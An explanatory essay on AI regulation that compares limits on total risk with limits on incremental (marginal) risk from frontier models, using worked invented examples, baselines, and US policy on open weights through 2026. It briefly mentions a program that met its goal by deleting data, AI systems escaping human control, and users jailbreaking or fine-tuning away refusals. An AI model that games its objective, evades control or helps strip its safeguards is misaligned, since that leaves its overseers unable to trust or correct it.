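# Regulating Incremental Rather Than Total Risk When a Technology's Future Capabilities Are Uncertain

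## Incremental risk and total risk

A law on a hazardous technology can limit total risk (the expected harm from all sources combined) or incremental risk (the harm that each new product, developer or release adds). Regulators of nuclear power, air pollution, medical devices and banks faced this choice long before it arose for AI. The choice is harder for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because even their developers cannot predict what the models will be able to do.

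Suppose a regulator is assessing a new model that its developer wants to release. Tests have shown some of its abilities, but nobody knows what users will build with it over the next two years, and several rival models of about the same ability are already on sale. The total risk, meaning the level of danger after the release, may be alarming. The incremental risk, meaning how much the release changes that danger, may still be very small, since anyone who wants to cause harm could use a rival model instead.

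### Three numbers for one model

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. That is the wording, more or less, of ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry it over to AI. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and monitoring the risk of AI systems continually, has a more compact version: risk is the expected magnitude of harm. To calculate it, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the harm in each by its probability, and adds up the results. Write S for the set of AI systems in the world. Then

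R(S) = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given S) × (harm in that outcome).

The unit can be deaths, money or anything else, as long as it stays the same throughout. An expected value doesn't show how likely or how severe the possible harms are. Two expected deaths a year may mean two deaths every year or a one-in-a-million annual chance of an event that kills two million, and a regulator may have good reason to be stricter about the catastrophe.

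Now let i be the new system. Three quantities matter:

- Total risk is R(S with i), the expected harm from all systems and background causes once i has joined them.
- Incremental risk is R(S with i) − R(S), the difference that i makes to the world as it stands.
- Stand-alone risk is R(i alone) − R(none), the harm i would add if no comparable system existed.

An invented example shows how much incremental and total risk can differ. Suppose that some kind of attack would kill an expected 100 people a year in a world without AI. With today's models, the figure is 130, and adding a new model would raise it to 132. If the new model were the only AI system, the figure would be 128. The table pairs each quantity with a legal limit, which is also invented.

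| Quantity | Deaths a year | Limit | Decision on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 132 | 120 | Refuse |
| Incremental risk | 132 − 130 = 2 | 5 | Allow |
| Stand-alone risk | 128 − 100 = 28 | 20 | Refuse, or demand stronger safeguards |

Total risk was already 130 deaths a year, ten above the ceiling, before the developer applied. Refusing the application would save two lives a year in expectation but leave the total above the ceiling, so a regulator who meant to enforce it would have to do something about the models already in use. The limit on incremental risk avoids this problem, but it allows a model that would have looked dangerous had it arrived first. Under the stand-alone limit, the regulator holds back a model because it could add 28 deaths a year, even though it will add two under current conditions.

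The new model's incremental risk is 2 deaths rather than 28 because its risk overlaps with that of today's models. Today's models add 30 deaths to the background figure and the new model alone would add 28, but together they add only 32, not 58. An attacker could cause the other 26 deaths with either the old models or the new one, so the simple sum counts them twice. Subtracting them from the new model's stand-alone risk gives the increment, 28 − 26 = 2.

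Overlap can also be negative. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that someone could do more harm by using two models with slightly different abilities together than by using either alone. If the new model complemented the old ones in this way and raised the total to 165, its increment would be 35, more than its stand-alone risk. So the increment is not always the smallest of the three numbers a regulator might look at, and it is not small by definition.

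### "Marginal" and "absolute"

AI policy papers usually call incremental risk "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to popularize the term in AI policy. It examines how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the release of any model and uses "counterfactually" for the comparison with what would have happened without the release. Marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline, which is the state of the world it is measured against.

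Some readers took "marginal risk" to mean "minor risk", as "marginal" often means "minor" in ordinary English. The open-model framework's developers had to clarify that they were comparing open models with the alternatives and were not claiming that the danger was low. "Marginal" here means "additional", as it does in an economist's "marginal cost", so a marginal risk can be enormous.

"Absolute risk" is a worse term because it has several meanings. Williams and colleagues use it for the total amount of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, uses it for the risk left after the company's own safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk managers call the level before safeguards inherent risk and the level after them residual risk. Analysts can calculate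 each of the three numbers in the table with or without safeguards, so a figure for "the risk of the model" means little until its author says which number it is and whether it accounts for safeguards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms even though its marginal contribution to the total may be limited. The model in the example, with its 28 and its 2, roughly fits that description.

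"Absolute" can also mean "not a percentage". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the new model adds two deaths, which raises the toll by about 1.5%. If the toll before its release had been four, the same two deaths would have raised it by 50%.

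### Four kinds of AI risk

The attack in the example is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In an accident, a system fails or gives a wrong answer and causes unintended harm to people, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice. In a loss of control, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Structural change covers harm from changes that widespread use of AI makes to work, institutions or habits. Bengio and colleagues call this systemic risk, a term with a narrower legal meaning in the European Union's AI Act.

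Bengio and colleagues group accidents and loss of control under "malfunctions", but it is better to separate them when estimating incremental risk. A new model tends to add little misuse risk when similar models exist, because an attacker who already has one capable model gains little from another like it. Williams and colleagues observe that accidents rise with the number of users. A new model that attracts people who had never used AI therefore adds accidents regardless of what rivals have released, although one that only takes customers from an equally faulty rival may add almost none.

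*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which analysts first estimate the risk of, for example, a cyberattack without language models, using historical rates and case studies, and then estimate how much the models add. The procedure applies differently to loss of control, because that risk doesn't exist without AI and R(none) is therefore zero. A regulator can still ask how much one more system adds to the risk from those already running, but there is no historical rate from before AI to compare it with. Harm from structural change is hard to attribute to any particular i in the first place.

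### Why future capabilities are uncertain

All of these numbers depend on what the new system can do, which developers learn late and incompletely. When they train a model with more computing power, its average performance improves by a fairly predictable amount, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models showed no gradual improvement as they grew, then improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and whether better methods could predict them.

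Overall progress can also speed up suddenly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compares the model, which appeared in April 2026, with its predecessor of two months earlier. Scores on a composite index of capabilities had been rising by about 15.7 points a year. Between the two models they rose by about eight points, which would have taken six months at the old pace. The eight-point figure is an estimate by eye from a published graph, so it is imprecise, but the break in the trend is clear. A regulator who extrapolated the earlier trend in February would have underestimated the capabilities of the model that appeared in April.

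A model's capabilities can keep growing after release because users continue to improve it. They connect it to a web browser or a calculator, write better prompts, train it further on special data (called fine-tuning), or build "scaffolding", software that lets copies of the model divide up a long task. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to match the gain from each technique on a test. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Teaching a model to use a handful of tools, including a calculator and a search engine, matched an increase of over 20 times on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, but used only about 0.1% of the original training's computing power. Encouraging a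 model to reason step by step matched an increase of over nine times on many tests with no further training, though each answer then took about ten times as much computing.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues drew them from other people's published results and did not run experiments, and a gain on one kind of test often does not carry over to others. But the difference in cost is so large that these limitations hardly matter. They estimated that the computing to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost around $50 million, and found that fine-tuning sometimes cost less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be under $5,000 for GPT-4. Very few organisations could pay for the training, but a great many people and organisations could pay for the fine-tuning, including some unknown to both the developer and the regulator.

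In the notation, i is not fixed, because the regulator decides about the model as it stands on the day of release, while the harm depends on everything people later make of it. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and cut off access if something goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues note that this is not possible with an open-weight model, since nobody can recall downloaded copies, users can train away the built-in refusals, and the developer does not see what happens on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that policies on development and deployment may need to anticipate later enhancements. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of ability that testers currently consider hazardous. A wider buffer will apply these measures to more harmless models, and nobody has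 a good way to say how wide it should be.

Even perfect knowledge of a model's abilities would not be enough to calculate R(S with i). Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not the risk itself. To estimate expected deaths from a test score, an analyst also needs to know who would want to attack, whom they would target, and which steps between the model's answer and the injury might fail. Much of the published work on AI risk measures capabilities without estimating the harm that would result.

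### Risk and uncertainty

The word "risk" often implies that someone knows the odds. Ziosi and colleagues report that US aviation authorities set a numerical limit, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work towards such a figure because they designed the aircraft part by part and have long records of how the parts fail. Uncertainty, in the stricter sense, means that nobody knows the odds, or even all the possible outcomes.

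In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Howell (2024) argues that generative AI involves uncertainty, but that lawmakers in the US and the EU have treated it as a matter of risk. In Howell's view, risk management requires knowledge of outcomes that nobody has. It cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and some harm is inevitable while society learns what the new systems do. Howell prefers rules for specific uses, together with insurance and other ways to remedy harm after it occurs.

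The case that uncertainty about AI is deep is stronger than the case for the proposed remedy. Touzet and colleagues agree that the uncertainty is deep and attribute it mostly to missing knowledge. There is little historical data, outsiders often lack access to the models, and developers create a model by fitting billions of numbers to data instead of designing it from parts they understand. But they conclude that analysts should do more risk modeling, by writing out the paths from a hazard to a harm and giving each step a range that reflects its uncertainty. That will reduce some of the ignorance. Compensation after the event works well when the harm is bounded and someone is left who can pay, but it works badly for a catastrophe.

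The two positions partly concern different outcomes. An old definition of risk by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, which Touzet and colleagues also use, has three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. An analyst who can describe an AI-assisted cyberattack but has only a vague idea of its probability can still use a range in the formula for R(S). But the sum omits any outcome that nobody has thought of, however carefully the analyst estimates the probabilities of the others.

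Planners in climate and disaster policy partly address this with robust decision making. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them, without first agreeing on how likely each future is. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the suitability of such methods for frontier AI is largely untested. For now, R(S) depends more on judgement than on measurement. One competent analyst might put the total in the example at 110 and another at 400, so a regulator who writes a limit on it into law must also decide whose estimate counts.

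## The case for regulating the increment

The argument for limiting incremental risk rests on four premises. Writers on AI policy usually defend one or two of them at a time, but the argument needs them all:

1. Nobody can estimate the total risk from a technology with unknown future capabilities well enough to write the figure into law.
2. Regulators can still estimate the difference that one product makes. Whatever they don't know about the rest of the world is the same with the product as without it, so it drops out when they subtract.
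3. The law should burden people only for what they can change, and a developer can change only what its own product adds.
4. Capabilities arrive in steps that people can observe. Lawmakers can therefore start with light rules and tighten them as dangerous abilities appear.

These premises hold fairly well for ordinary products but less well for the catastrophic risks that prompted many of the proposals to regulate frontier AI.

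### Estimating the total

Estimates of the total risk from AI are poor, partly because there is little historical data. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI also point out that nobody has all the relevant facts, because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. The paper recommends that risk estimates should inform but not determine decisions about releasing a model.

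People disagree much more about what follows from this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, argued in July 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on the record of similar events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. In their view, extinction by AI has no such record or theory, so forecasters can only guess. They also argued that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people may reject. Kapoor, who doubts these estimates of total risk, was also the lead author of the framework that judges open-weight models by their marginal risk.

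Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have never waited for exact figures. Policymakers acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks roughly. Taken seriously, the liberty principle would also invalidate a large part of existing law. Tokson also denies that the probability of extinction is pure guesswork, because a forecaster can break the scenario into parts that have precedents, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Programs already outperform people in narrow fields such as chess. Some have pursued the wrong goal, like one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

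Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives a very imprecise estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts each of three parts between 5% and 50%, which is a reasonable range given how distant the precedents are. The product lies between 0.0125% and 12.5%, a thousandfold range. A legislature couldn't enforce a ceiling with an estimate this imprecise, but it could still reasonably decide to act, since even the bottom of the range is a one-in-8,000 chance that everyone dies. The premise is therefore right about ceilings, but it isn't a reason to leave catastrophic risk alone.

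Tokson also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. If this is the well-known survey that the research group AI Impacts published in January 2024, "majority" is generous, because the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, though even 38% would be cause for concern.

When the odds are unknown, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This method needs no precise probabilities, but it supports regulation only if regulation improves the worst case. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, doubt that restrictions would do so. They argue that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If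 strict regulation could also end in catastrophe, maximin no longer clearly favours it. The disagreement is then about whether a particular restriction would lower the chance of disaster, which can't be determined from a wide range of estimates of total risk.

On the other side of the dispute, Howell accepts conventional risk management for older, rule-based AI, which engineers specified with mathematical precision. Howell argues that generative models are different because developers build them for endless variety and people use them inside institutions that are hard to predict. If this makes the outcomes unknowable, regulators also cannot know how much one product changes them, which is a problem for incremental regulation. The case for regulating the increment requires that total risk be very uncertain but the risk added by a product be only slightly uncertain.

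### When the unknowns cancel

Such ignorance does exist. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy will still give the right weight for a cat, if its owner steps on it first with the cat and then without. Suppose in the same way that a kind of accident kills somewhere between 50 and 500 people a year, and that a new product adds two deaths whatever the true figure is. The total with the product lies between 52 and 502. But if U stands for the unknown background toll, the increment is

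R(S with i) − R(S) = (U + 2) − U = 2.

Subtraction doesn't cancel a scale's error if the error is a percentage. A scale that reads 10% too heavy will also overstate the cat's weight by 10%, and misuse behaves more like this. In a simple model, the expected deaths per year from some kind of attack are N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the number of deaths when it does. If a new AI system raises p by an amount u, it adds N × u × H deaths. Suppose H is 1,000, p rises from 2% to 3%, and N could be anywhere from 1 to 100 because nobody knows how many people will try. Expected deaths are then between 20 and 2,000 a year before the release, and the increment is between 10 and 1,000. Both ranges span a factor of a hundred, so subtracting has not reduced the proportional uncertainty that comes from N.

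The system increases the toll by half whether there is one attempt or a hundred, so a laboratory that tests how much a model helps people with a harmful task can report a relative increase without knowing anything about terrorists. But lawmakers need the absolute increase, because the same percentage can mean very different numbers of deaths. Calculating the absolute increase requires N and H, which only the government knows, if anyone does.

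Unknown future technology causes a further problem. Take the model from the earlier example, which raises the annual toll from 130 to 132. Suppose that another company later brings out a tool for automating laboratory work, j, which by itself would raise the toll from 130 to 135, and that the model and the tool together raise it to 180. The interaction between them is

R(S with i and j) − R(S with i) − R(S with j) + R(S) = 180 − 132 − 135 + 130 = 43.

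Risks are additive when this quantity is zero. Here it is 43, so the model's increment has grown from 2 to 45 (180 − 135) although the model has not changed. Testing it on the day of release could not have revealed this, because the tool did not yet exist. People gave up on the total because of unknowns like what later inventions will make possible, and the increment depends on the same unknowns whenever technologies work better together.

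For many accidents, it is reasonable to assume that the risks add up. When a chatbot gives one user bad medical advice, this seldom changes how much harm it does to the next user, and after a few months there are complaints and hospital records to count. But the assumption is poor for attacks that need several tools, or for a loss of control in which several AI systems interact.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, divides the cases differently. Where AI makes an existing risk worse, as with cyberattacks, the paper advises that a limit should usually apply to the increase, stated in absolute terms. Where AI creates a new risk, as in rogue AI scenarios, the limit should apply to the full level. The earlier figures illustrate the likely reasoning. Of the 130 deaths from attacks, 100 would have happened without AI, so it makes little sense to hold AI developers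 to a limit on the total. If the danger were rogue AI instead, AI would cause all the deaths. The toll would rise from 30 to 32, and a limit on only the two added deaths would leave out nearly all the harm the industry does.

This is a sensible rule, but it means the argument doesn't cover one of the most feared risks. It also requires someone to decide which risks are new. If a chatbot helps a terrorist release a known virus, it makes an existing kind of attack more effective. But if an AI system designed a virus that no biologist could have made, one regulator might call the attack a worse case of bioterrorism and another might call it a new danger, and they would apply different limits.

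### What a developer can change

Holding people responsible only for what they can change seems fair and sensible. In the running example, a developer that withholds its model prevents two deaths a year but can do nothing about the other 130. A penalty based on all 132 would punish it for deaths due to its rivals and to criminals who never use AI.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) applies this idea to open-weight models. It calls their marginal risk the critical question and describes the evidence for that risk as quite limited. The brief notes that sexual images of children and of people who never consented, among the better-documented harms of open models, came from image generators that take far less computing power to train than the large models that proposed licensing schemes would cover. Licensing would therefore have missed the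 developers who could affect this harm and burdened others who could not. For a similar reason, Stanford HAI objects to making developers liable for whatever others generate with modified versions of their models.

Limited evidence does not mean limited risk, though, and whether a technology is released can depend on who has to produce the evidence. Early ignorance favours release if a government must prove a marginal risk before it may act, but counts against release if the developer must prove that there is none. The principle about burdens doesn't specify which of them should have to provide the proof.

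It also does not say what counts as something a developer can change. A developer can't control its competitors, but it chooses its own safeguards, how long to test and whether to publish the weights. Once it publishes the weights, it has little control over the model. That is a reason to be lenient with the developer about what strangers do with the model a year later, but an equally good reason to scrutinize the decision to publish.

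Some people object more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that nobody can hold the supplier responsible for every use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* agrees and argues that regulators should therefore specify which effects count, much as tort and criminal law require more than causation. It considers limits on AI companies most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and where no other business that a court could hold accountable stands between the developer and the harm.

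The principle still leaves out harms that only a legislature can prevent. No developer acting alone can prevent the 26 deaths a year that attackers could cause with either the old models or the new one, so no developer's increment includes them. A law that bound all the developers could prevent those deaths. The principle limits what a legislature may fairly ask of one company, but it does not require the legislature to ignore such harms.

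### Old dangers and new ones

In "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation" (1983), Peter Huber, an American lawyer with a doctorate in engineering, gave a different reason for caution about regulating new technology. He observed that American regulators treat new hazards far more strictly than established ones. A new drug or reactor needs approval first, and the applicant must prove that it is safe. An old product stays on the market until an agency proves that it is too dangerous. If the new technology is the safer of the two, a strict approval process keeps the more dangerous one in use longer.

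In a hypothetical region that uses 100 units of electricity a year, old power stations kill 20 people per unit generated and new ones kill two. Under light rules, new stations supply 40 units, and the annual death toll is 60 × 20 + 40 × 2 = 1,280. Strict rules halve the death rate of new stations but make them so expensive that they supply only ten units. The toll is then 90 × 20 + 10 × 1 = 1,810, which is 530 more deaths than under light rules, even though each new station is safer.

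Winter and Bullock think something like this happened with nuclear power. They write that regulatory barriers kept nuclear energy from competing on cost, and that the resulting air pollution has probably cut short hundreds of thousands of lives. The number depends on how much of nuclear energy's cost came from regulation, which economists dispute. Winter and Bullock also point out that hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. Huber's argument applies to a nuclear power station because it can replace a coal plant, but not to a privately owned bomb, which doesn't make anything else safer.

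For AI, the increment therefore depends on what a new model replaces. When people switch to a chatbot that gives better medical advice, they stop using a worse one, so a rule that delays the better chatbot may well lead to deaths. Attackers, however, use whichever model helps them most. Releasing a safer model doesn't stop them from using an older one, because downloaded copies of open-weight models keep working as long as someone has a computer to run them.

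Huber's argument also supports subtracting the harm that a new product prevents from the harm it causes. In the example, each unit of electricity from a new station causes 2 deaths and prevents 20, so its increment is 2 − 20 = −18 deaths. A rule that counted only the harm new products cause, and left existing products alone, would repeat the division that Huber criticised. The limit of five deaths in the earlier table is open to this criticism because it places no restriction on the models that already account for 30 deaths.

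### Waiting for dangerous abilities to appear

If capabilities arrive in visible steps, lawmakers don't have to predict them. They can sort models into tiers by the capabilities they show in tests and attach heavier duties to the higher tiers. This works only if the time between the first sign of a capability and the first serious harm is longer than the government needs to notice, decide and enforce. Enforcement must also still be able to prevent the harm by then.

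Sudden jumps threaten the first condition. With Claude Mythos Preview, about six months' worth of progress at the previous pace came within two months. The US government also took about two months to get from an executive order on testing frontier models, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, to a first meeting with companies about a voluntary framework in August. Governments can move faster when they have to. On June 12 the Commerce Department acted quickly but very crudely when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide.

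Some increases in capability are not visible when they happen. Winter and Bullock note that a model may have abilities that even its creators do not know about at first, and users add more through the cheap improvements that Davidson and colleagues measured. Testing before release therefore shows only the minimum a model can do. This is tolerable with a closed model because the developer can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did very quickly.

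Open weights violate the second condition because nobody can recall them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, observe that open models were rapidly catching up with closed ones, and that users can defeat their safeguards by fine-tuning or by "jailbreaking" (writing prompts that get past the refusals). If a developer publishes a model in January and researchers discover in March that it can do something dangerous, a rule that lawmakers pass in April will cover the next model but can do very little about the one already released.

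Whether a developer can cut off access to a model after release can determine whether it is better to release the model now or wait. In an invented example, a new model would save ten lives a year through its use in medicine, but there is a 5% chance that users will discover a dangerous ability within the first year. If the weights are public by then, 300 people will die. Publishing the weights now would therefore cause 0.05 × 300 = 15 expected deaths, while waiting a year to find out would mean ten fewer lives saved, so it is better to wait. If the developer keeps the model closed and can cut off access once the danger is apparent, perhaps 30 people die in the bad case. Release would then cause 1.5 expected deaths, so it is better to release. The calculation assumes that somebody studies the model during the year of waiting. If nobody does, the delay means ten fewer lives saved without revealing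 whether the model is dangerous.

### American policy on open weights

The US government's first major report on open-weight models recommended monitoring rather than immediate restrictions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, delivered it on July 30, 2024, in response to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The NTIA saw no need at that point to restrict companies from making the key components of powerful AI systems widely available (Fortune, 2024). It judged open models by their marginal risks and benefits, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting the release of weights. This policy is close to the four-premise argument, and its success depends on the monitoring.

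The Trump administration went from tolerating open models to promoting them. Its July 2025 AI plan called for developers to make open models freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify, according to The Jerusalem Post. A year later, rising concern about cyberattacks led to the June 2026 executive order and the voluntary framework, under which the government reviews advanced models for 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited people briefed on the framework, who said it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either criterion. They also said it excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

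Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, mention that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. Being some months behind does not make an open model's incremental risk small. A closed model refuses many dangerous requests, and its developer can watch for the rest, so an attacker may get more from a weaker model without refusals than from a stronger one that has them. Under the framework, the government reviews closed models before release but not open ones, which is odd because it could later order a closed model off the market, while nobody can withdraw an open one.

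Officials seem to have been aware of the problem. On August 4 they told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. China makes this difficult because the framework depends on voluntary cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thought the framework was never going to suit Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The text was still secret in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

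The US government has taken other measures against Chinese AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, and describes a narrower mix of bans on government purchases, technical defences against copying and support for American competitors. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in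 China and certain other countries. The rule also formally repeals a Biden-era regulation, never enforced, that would have controlled the export of some closed models' weights while exempting published ones.

In late 2026 the United States was trying to slow the training of Chinese models while leaving Americans largely free to publish and download weights. Industry wants to keep that freedom. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance told lawmakers on December 2 that businesses in many sectors benefit from open models, partly through lower costs.

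Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones at home and hand leadership in open models to other countries. This includes an incremental argument that stopping an American model prevents little misuse if a Chinese laboratory has already published an equally capable one. That argument is persuasive for a model that matches what people can already download, but it does not apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability. A commentary in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models, like those of closed ones, should reduce the foreseeable dangers of everyday use to acceptable levels. This is the better position on accidents, since an equally faulty rival product does little to excuse a developer for selling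 its own.

### Light rules and heavy preparation

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid overregulating AI for now and meanwhile build the capacity to regulate it well. The aim is to keep the benefits of waiting without leaving governments unprepared for the danger. Winter and Bullock see a real possibility that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution will arrive within ten years, but are deeply uncertain about what it will be able to do. They argue that such a technology will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

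Winter and Bullock draw on the record of earlier predictions to argue for restraint. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. The government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Rules also tend to stick, so an early mistake is hard to correct. But they also oppose leaving everything to the market until a threat is obvious. It takes time to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure tests and draft flexible legal powers, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. It may also panic and regulate badly.

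Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its budget. They would have governments spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on this preparation, as long as it places only a negligible burden on AI companies. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure for a 5% chance of improving how the transition goes.

Of the arguments for light rules, this one best accounts for how fast AI is developing. A plan to tighten rules gradually most needs a short delay between the first sign of a dangerous ability and an effective response, and experts who already have access to the models and legal powers to act could shorten that delay. The NTIA's evidence-collection programme would have been more valuable with such experts supporting it. The proposal helps less with open weights. A well-staffed agency might find out sooner that a published model is dangerous,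 but it still could not recall the copies. To prevent the harm, it would have to delay some releases while it tested them, and that burden would not be negligible for a developer whose competitors are months behind.

Light rules can be as hard to change as strict ones. The exemption for open models has already given businesses cheap AI that they build into their products, and the letter with more than 230 signatories shows how many organisations are ready to defend it. A government that plans to tighten the rules later will face their opposition, and will probably have to justify the change with test results that the public cannot see.

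## Choosing the baseline

The size of an incremental risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. In the formula R(S with i) − R(S), S is the world as it stands, including rival models, but an analyst could just as correctly start from a different world. The choice makes an unusually large difference with AI because the world as it stands changes every few months, and the companies that choose the baseline also release the models that change it.

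### One model, three increments

Williams and colleagues describe four baselines for frontier AI. Testers can compare a model with what people achieve on the same task without it, or with the state of the world at an earlier date, such as when the best models were those of 2023. A developer can also compare its new model with its previous one or with its competitors' models.

In the opening example, a new model raises the annual toll of some attack from 130 deaths to 132. Suppose that its developer already sells an older, weaker model, and that the toll would be 103 if this older model were the only AI system in the world. The new model then has three different increments:

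| Baseline | Toll in the baseline | Toll with the new model | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 128 | 28 |
| Only the developer's previous model | 103 | 128 | 25 |
| All the models now on the market | 130 | 132 | 2 |

In the middle row the new model replaces the old one, as when a company upgrades its product.

All three increments are correct, but they measure different things. A legislature can use the 28 to judge how dangerous this kind of model is. The developer can use the 25 to judge how much more dangerous its product has become, and a regulator can use the 2 to judge how many deaths a year it would prevent by blocking this release and doing nothing else. The limit of five deaths in the earlier example would stop the model under either of the first two baselines and allow it under the last. If a legislature sets such a limit but lets each developer choose the baseline,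 developers can often avoid the limit by choosing the baseline that gives the smallest increment.

If the baseline is a fixed date, the measured increment depends on the date chosen. If the models of 2023 gave attackers almost no help, a 2023 baseline yields an increment close to 28. A baseline set last month, when nearly all of today's rivals were already on sale, yields an increment close to 2. Because a fixed date doesn't move, one company's release cannot make the next company's model look safer. But as search engines and office software come with AI built in, testers will find it harder to observe how people would manage with the tools of 2023.

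The previous model is the most convenient baseline, since the developer has both models and can run the same tests on each. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in November 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the method favours developers whose last model was already dangerous. If the older model in the example had brought the toll to 125 instead of 103, the same new model would have added only 3 deaths.

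Regulators in other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to stop standards from falling. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (French initials for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest precedent they find for such an argument is in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories work under strict official oversight.

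### Before AI or after it

Alaga and Chen reduced the choice to two types in their 2025 workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which type they meant. Two companies could therefore both report a "small marginal risk" for the model in the example, one because it considers 28 deaths small and the other because it counted only 2.

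Alaga and Chen worry most about a shift towards post-AI baselines. Each new model could then look safe compared with earlier ones, while the combined danger from all of them became unacceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies, similarly warned in June 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". It suggested that companies might benefit from harmonizing their practices. The warning carries some weight because it came from the industry itself, although the Forum did not specify what the common practices should be.

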